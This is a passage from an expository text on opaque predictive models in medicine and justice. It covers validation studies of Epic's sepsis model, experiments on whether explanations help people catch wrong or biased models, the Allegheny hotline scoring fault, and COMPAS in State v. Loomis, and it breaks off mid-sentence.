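In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had begun to act before the patient met the criteria. In the period when a warning could have told them something new, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may occur simply because a record contains less information early in a stay, but either way the model is little help to a doctor who needs an early warning.

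Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model also performed poorly in two public emergency departments in Houston. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, its alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, with a PPV of 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. The researchers suspect that the model did badly because most of these patients were Hispanic or Black and poor, unlike those in Epic's original data, but they did not test this by comparing its accuracy across groups.

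A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals gives a firmer clue to why results differ. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have abnormal test results for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out.

Epic responded to the 2024 findings by citing hospitals that had published better patient outcomes with the same model, according to Becker's Hospital Review. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who have just started a campaign against sepsis tend to diagnose milder cases as well, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts prevent no deaths.

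### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Like the pneumonia GA2M, it consists of many small decision trees, but the trees can combine its 66 features freely, so it has no set of curves to inspect. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* indicate that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

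Wong, who had worked on the 2021 study, and a larger group then tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own past records and had just begun to use it. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and worsening organ function, and discarded all scores from after a patient met those criteria. For each system, they then looked for the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

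| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

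Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depended much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

But the results varied a lot between hospitals. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose patients all came from large academic hospitals that take the most complicated cases. Sepsis at these hospitals more often began after admission, when it is harder to predict. The thresholds varied even more than the AUCs. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

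The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour of care without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

Another weakness is that doctors could see the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, an order for a culture and antibiotics counts as evidence of a suspected infection, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make a patient a recorded case of sepsis, which the model is then counted as having predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the switch and that doctors had already been getting alerts from version 1, which makes a large distortion unlikely.

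### How the sepsis rate changes what an alert means

As in the loan example, PPV depends on how common the outcome is, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have sepsis and get flagged. The denominator adds those who get flagged without having it. With Michigan's figures:

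PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%

This matches the published value. With MetroHealth's figures:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.0501 ≈ 22%

The published value is 20%. The difference is due to rounding, since a specificity of 95.7%, which rounds to 96%, would give 20%. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but an alert at MetroHealth was more likely to be right because the model raised so few false alarms there.

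Now suppose that MetroHealth had its own sepsis rate but Michigan's specificity of 83%:

PPV = 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.17 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.1777 ≈ 6%

Out of 10,000 patients, the model would still flag 108 with sepsis, but it would also flag about 1,670 without sepsis, instead of about 390. A manager who expected, from Michigan's report, that 13% of alerts would be right would find that only 6% were.

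This calculation changes one number and holds the others fixed, but the others would also change if the model moved to another hospital. Specificity depends on the patients who don't have sepsis. Those at Michigan were probably harder to tell apart from septic patients than those at MetroHealth, most of whom went home within hours, so the same model might have had a higher specificity at MetroHealth. A hospital can't know in advance how well the model will perform, so it has to measure this on its own patients.

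### Results that depend on the test

Even within one health system, the model's measured accuracy depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it on 198,494 new encounters without showing anyone the scores, so the alerts could not influence the outcomes. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. The number of sepsis cases among these same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

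The mix of patients also affected the AUC. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75, so the 0.89 is a poor guide to how well the model works for inpatients.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2 kept its accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors had recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. In the four-system study, the same check lowered the AUC by no more than 0.02, so the model's accuracy may still depend on doctors having already recognised sepsis in some hospitals.

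In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question the usual way of calculating the AUC. They ran version 2 silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Tufts system near Boston. First they gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. Then they went through the stays hour by hour and tested whether patients with higher recent scores were more likely to develop sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for each true one.

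The hourly test is closer to what a doctor faces, reacting to an alert without knowing how the stay will end. The one-score method also ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. Still, 0.62 can't be compared directly with the tuned hospitals' results, because the methods differ. In the four-system study, AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 when calculated from every score separately with a 12-hour prediction window.

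The Tufts results also cast doubt on a common remedy for excessive alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for some hours after the first, and calculated that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated such a pause, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time.

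### A simple formula that travelled badly

Version 1 was by far the simpler model, a single weighted sum. Epic kept it proprietary but insisted that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, version 1 was secret from patients and most outside researchers, but not from the hospitals that relied on it. A hospital could have learned from the formula that antibiotic orders raised the score, but Michigan could not have used it alone to predict that the AUC there would be 0.63, because the AUC also depended on Michigan's patients and on when its doctors ordered tests.

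The tree ensemble is much harder to follow and did better wherever researchers compared the two. So an opaque model can do well in many places even when a transparent one transfers poorly. These results do not show that complexity helped, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the inputs and the type of model at the same time, and all four systems tuned the new version before the test. It is also unclear how much tuning helped, since the untuned model at Tufts reached 0.86 with one score per stay, well within the range of the tuned ones.

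A hospital that trains the model on its own patients partly avoids the problem of transfer, because the tuned model no longer comes entirely from elsewhere. But this training requires data, and small hospitals collect it slowly. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need about 20 years to collect the 250,000 encounters that the whole group used for training.

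### A network that recognised the hospital

Models that read medical images can fail in new hospitals for another reason. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, a study of 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources.

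A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A network could also identify which of the hospitals had taken an image, with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the metal marker that staff place beside the patient to show left and right, which looked different in each hospital. Knowing the hospital was very useful for prediction, since ranking images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

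Researchers call this a shortcut. Testing the network on a random held-out set of the images does not reveal it, because those images carry the same markers. The shortcut fails only at a hospital whose markers were absent from the training images, or where the link between marker and disease no longer holds.

Later studies found the same weakness in other models. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals, and saliency maps showed that they relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image. These post-hoc explanations helped identify the problem after the test on outside X-rays had revealed it. Training on data from more hospitals does not reliably fix the problem. Rhys Compton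 and colleagues reported in *When More is Less* (2023) that in 43% of the settings they tried, a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals did worse for its worst-served group of patients than a network trained on X-rays from one.

### London's case for unexplained tools

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends the medical use of opaque models. He observes that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its effects. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them have also turned out to be useless or harmful, because medical knowledge of causes is incomplete. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation, and that patients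 would suffer if doctors chose a less accurate model because they could understand it. His defense depends on regulators restricting each model to the specific task for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

Researchers discovered the failure of version 1 of the sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might make such local tests impossible, but several teams have since tested the later version, a tree ensemble, simply by running it. These teams all worked in large health systems, though, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis models without doing their own tests.

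London's comparison with drugs is less convincing. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but hospitals set different thresholds for the sepsis model, and tuning changes the model itself. Patients' responses to a drug also vary, but a trial of aspirin at one hospital is a much better guide to its effects elsewhere than Michigan's results are to the model's performance at MetroHealth. Calling a model "validated" also leaves out the choices made in testing it. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 on the same patients, depending on which scores the researchers counted, and a vendor could truthfully report the higher figure.

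Knowing something about how the model worked helped in making those choices. Anyone who knew that the inputs included antibiotic orders would readily suspect label leakage, and Kamran and colleagues used that suspicion to decide where to cut off the scores. London can accept this, because a list of inputs is far less than an explanation of each result. But a company that keeps the inputs secret makes its model harder to test properly.

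The drug comparison also sets a higher standard than the sepsis studies have met. Regulators approve drugs because patients in trials do better with them, but an accurate alert helps a patient only if doctors start treatment sooner because of it. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 reduced deaths, and both call for studies of its effect on patients.

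## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice a wrong or unfair model

Hospitals that use an opaque model usually leave the final decision to a clinician, who is supposed to overrule the model when it is wrong. Many designers add explanations to help clinicians do this. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The worry is over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or leaving it a decision that it should not make. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations prevent over-reliance, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

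### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment in *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each participant read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

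Six of the cases came with a model's predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the predictions with a heat map of the X-ray (a saliency map), and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density in old people.

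| | Accuracy of diagnosis | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | about 73% | |
| Accurate model, no heat map | about 76% | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat map | about 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | about 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | about 64% | −9.0 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The harm from a biased model was also much larger than the benefit from an accurate one. Without heat maps, a model would make a hospital's diagnoses worse overall if it behaved like the biased ones for more than about one patient in five. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three, if the small gains in the table are real.

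Jabbour's account of the failure is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. For the elderly patient, the clinician has to see that the highlighted bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, realise that their density reveals age, and conclude that the model is using age in place of signs of disease. Then she has to disregard the prediction and make the diagnosis herself. The heat map shows only a location, so even if it highlights the lungs, she can't tell whether the model has interpreted them correctly.

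Saliency maps helped the researchers who examined the COVID-19 detectors, but those researchers already knew that something was wrong and were looking for the fault. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were trying to diagnose patients, and they had little chance to learn from six predictions that a model was wrong about elderly patients.

An experiment with specialists also found that heat maps added little to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency heat map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

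### More agreement or better judgement

Jabbour and her colleagues could detect the harm because they tested correct and incorrect advice separately. Some experiments include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a gain from explanations but acknowledges that its participants never saw a wrong recommendation. They could have got a perfect score by accepting every recommendation. Such a study can show that explanations make people more willing to follow a good model, but not that their trust is warranted.

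A test of warranted trust has to measure how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both rates for an AI adviser that was right in 75% of trials. It compares four displays that gave increasingly detailed advice.

| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

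People's overall accuracy follows from these rates:

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × acceptance of right advice) + (share that is wrong × rejection of wrong advice)

With the plainest display, overall accuracy comes to 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%. With the richest it comes to 66.9%, about five points higher. If people behaved the same way with an adviser that was right only 25% of the time, the richest display would instead lower their accuracy, from 49.8% to 45.9%. It made people agree more often whether or not the advice was good, so it raised their accuracy only because the advice usually was good.

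The experiment's results confirm this interpretation. For every percentage point by which people became more likely to accept correct advice, they became 0.88 points less likely to reject wrong advice. If they had simply agreed more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, the ratio would have been exactly one. They would also have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted all the advice. More than two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice.

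This problem affected much of the early research. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that had found explanations helpful. In almost all of them, the model on its own had done better than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When the model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

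Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With the model's help, they did better than either people or the model alone. But adding explanations brought no significant benefit over showing just the model's confidence. Explanations often raised participants' accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

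A pilot study suggests how this happens. The explanation highlighted the words in a beer review that supported the model's answer. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, a reader could stop at the highlighted praise and miss the complaint. When the researchers also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer, people accepted fewer wrong answers but were less accurate overall than with one-sided highlights. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed both sides only when the model was unsure, but this brought no significant improvement either.

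In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on predictions when they read a language model's persuasive explanations for them, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and their confidence did not match their accuracy any better. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and their timing more variable, which could matter in an emergency department.

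### When people can check the explanation

Another experiment with language models had a much better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people LSAT questions and the answers of a model that was right 60% of the time. Its participants scored as follows:

| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probability | 47.0% |
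| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

More agreement can't account for this gain, because people given the language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. They were also the only group to beat the model, though they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

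LSAT questions may suit explanations unusually well because each question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A loan officer can't check a forecast this way because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted. But this can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no benefit from explanations. Perhaps the newer explanations were better. A capable language model may also analyze a question better than the model whose answer it explains. If so, its text gives the reader new evidence about the question as well as an account of the answer.

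An explanation can also help by making people think again. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When a participant's first answer and the model's prediction were both wrong, the explanation sometimes led the participant to the right answer.

Other methods try to produce this effect deliberately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations from language models can increase reliance, whereas links to sources help people reject wrong answers. People also rely less on an answer if the language model expresses uncertainty in the first person. Systems that require some deliberation can reduce over-reliance, but people tend to like them less, so a company that chooses its design by asking users which version they prefer may reject such systems.

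### An apartment with three bathrooms

Heat maps and written arguments are post-hoc explanations, so people may miss errors because the explanation does not match the model. Showing people the model's own weights avoids this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to test whether seeing the weights helps people catch errors.

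Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The researchers randomly decided whether each person saw the model's weights and whether the model used two features or eight. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the predictions were the same in all conditions, except for one unusual apartment. Any difference in behaviour on the other apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

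The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see these weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied their model's predictions.

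To test whether people could catch a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and took no account of the single bedroom. People who saw the model's weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with all prices divided by ten.

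In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who were told this corrected the model about equally well with and without visible weights. Among the others, visible weights again made the correction worse.

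Transparency can help an inspector find a fault in a model even if it does not help the person who uses the model case by case. In the pneumonia case, readable rules let doctors spot the asthma error, but those doctors were examining the model before anyone used it, whereas the participants in the price experiments had to value one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves inspected the weights to work out which apartments would fool the model, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

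The participants were also laypeople who earned a flat fee of at most $2.50 and had no financial stake in the prices. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately.

### Judging whether a model is fair

People can check an estimate of an apartment's price against its sale price, but they may disagree about whether a model is fair even when they understand it equally well. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to rate from 1 to 7 how fairly software had predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers trained a simple model on data about defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, had assessed. Half the workers saw predictions from this model, which predicted a higher risk for African American defendants. The other half saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had altered to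 reduce the bias.

Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation:

- An influence explanation used plus and minus signs to show how strongly each feature affected predictions.
- A demographic explanation gave the percentage of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome.
- A sensitivity explanation listed the changes to this defendant's features that would have reversed the prediction.
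- A case-based explanation described how similar past defendants had turned out.

Workers rated the biased model as less fair than the altered one. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant had been of the other race. Sensitivity explanations exposed these cases more clearly than influence explanations did, which makes sense because the sensitivity explanations stated outright that changing the defendant's race would reverse the prediction.

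But this worked only for people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the workers considered it fair or had no firm view, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the altered one. Both groups learned the same fact from the explanation but disagreed about whether it mattered. With only about 20 workers for each combination of model and explanation, the finer differences are uncertain. The experiment also measured opinions about fairness, not what people would do about an unfair prediction.

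People's trust in a model can rise even when the model stays the same. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports a pilot study in which 58 people read about loan refusals by a single model, explained in varying detail. Participants who saw only the applicant's features rated the model's trustworthiness at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Those who also saw how important each feature was, and what changes would have led to approval, rated it at 3.8. Schoeffer and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small. An applicant may reasonably value the extra information, but it is not evidence that the refusal was correct.

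More detailed interviews can show how people reach such opinions. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained an Austrian algorithm for job-seekers to 30 people. Participants could then argue about its fairness, though the detail of their arguments depended on how well they had understood it. The algorithm, which the employment agency piloted in 2018 and later put on hold, rated some people's employment prospects lower because of their gender or nationality. In theory, a lower score could have brought them more support, so someone who saw only the negative weight could not tell whether it would harm or help them. Schmude and colleagues deliberately left open whether the algorithm was fair.

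In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured what people did as well as what they thought. They asked 350 people to predict which applicants would repay a small loan on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw an invented university instead, which could be a women's college and so act as a proxy for gender.

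Each participant judged ten applicants at a time. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay. The researchers calculated parity by dividing the approval rate for women by the rate for men. The model's ratio was 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. US anti-discrimination rules treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the model had failed this test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges had mostly female students. The results depended on what people could see:

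| | Gender visible | University visible |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | More people noticed the bias, but they approved fewer women | No more people noticed the bias, and they approved fewer women |
| Disclosure alone | No significant change | More people noticed the bias if told about the colleges, but their decisions were no fairer |
| Explanation and disclosure | They approved more women, but parity did not improve significantly | More people noticed the bias, and their decisions became fairer |

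A bar chart made the bias obvious when it showed a negative effect for "female", but not when it showed one for a particular college, because the reader had to know that the college admitted only women. No description of the model's weights could supply that fact about the college. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a similar difficulty with bone density and age.

It is harder to explain why people who recognised the gender bias still followed the model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped them rationalise its predictions. But participants also had a reason to follow the model, because women in the invented data did repay late more often. Explanations made participants' predictions more accurate and less equal. Treating women fairly would have made those predictions less accurate by the study's measure, and before the disclosure nobody had told participants that fairness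 was part of the task.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and no participant's decision affected a real patient or borrower. A software fault at a public agency let researchers study workers whose decisions did affect real people. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

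The tool uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one, with no explanation. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

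The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the corrected inputs and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. Most errors were small, but some changed whether a call counted as mandatory.

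The workers took the tool into account but did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls that the correct score would have made mandatory to investigate, they chose to investigate 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families in that range, they offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low and in 15% of the others.

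Workers also overrode some scores that were too high, though the pattern was weaker. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that workers corrected for inflated scores below the highest range.

Unlike the model, the workers heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history in the county's database, where the records were still correct. They had also screened calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to use those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this contributed to the good results. They add that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to trust the summary and stop checking the original records. The apartment experiments suggest that the second outcome is plausible.

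These overrides do not prove that workers noticed anything wrong with a score. A worker who read the records, formed her own view and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. The type of fault probably made this easier. A false zero changes an input only if the true value is not zero, so the errors must have affected families with something in their records, which a worker would often see when she looked them up. Errors involving information that workers also tended to overlook would have been harder to catch.

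The study also does not establish that the workers were right about the children. The "correct" score is only what the model would have estimated with proper inputs. An offer of services is a better check, but it depends on a social worker's judgement and is available only for families the county investigated. The fault also did not affect calls at random, which a planned experiment would have required, although deliberately showing workers false scores about real children would have been unethical.

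Even so, the hotline study includes conditions that the laboratory tasks leave out. The apartment and loan participants had little information beyond the features on the screen, no caller to listen to, no professional training in the task, and no supervisor to answer to. But Jabbour's clinicians had training and outside information, including a medical history that the X-ray did not contain, and the biased models still misled them. Those clinicians used unfamiliar models for a few minutes, while the hotline staff worked with the same tool for months.

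The county has since repaired the faulty queries. The study covers only the first 17 months of the tool's use, when some staff had done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who have never screened calls without a score, would override wrong scores as often.

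## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

Researchers could measure the effect of Allegheny County's database fault because they could recalculate each score from the correct inputs. People whom American courts or prisons score with COMPAS usually can't recalculate their scores, since the developer of COMPAS, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

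### What goes into the score

Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Staff fill in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. The questionnaire has 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. The questions cover criminal history and matters such as drug use, education and employment.

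The software scores three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores compare a person with a sample of other offenders, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence. A separate part of the report lists needs such as housing or addiction treatment.

Northpointe told ProPublica some of the factors behind the scores but withheld the calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that experts designed COMPAS rather than generating it with a standard machine-learning program. She thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the formula if they could see it. If so, COMPAS is opaque because its formula is secret, not because it is complex,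 and the company could make it understandable by publishing the formula.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known legal challenge to this secrecy came from Wisconsin. As Justice Bradley recounts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state supreme court's opinion, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing hearing included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks, and a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

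The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors to consider in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the judge's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways: he could not check the score's accuracy, the score described groups instead of him, and it took his gender into account. The state supreme court unanimously rejected all three arguments.

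On accuracy, Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes or offered other evidence that the scores were wrong. But this reply only addresses errors in the answers. If the formula gave too much weight to arrests, a defendant whose answers were all correct would have no mistake in the report to correct.

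Bradley took the point about groups more seriously. Wisconsin's corrections department itself said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. Bradley accepted that a sentence might violate due process if such a score decided it, but thought a judge could weigh the score along with other evidence.

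Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate and therefore served defendants too.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, judge whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. It forbade them to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also cannot be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe, and a judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and warn that:

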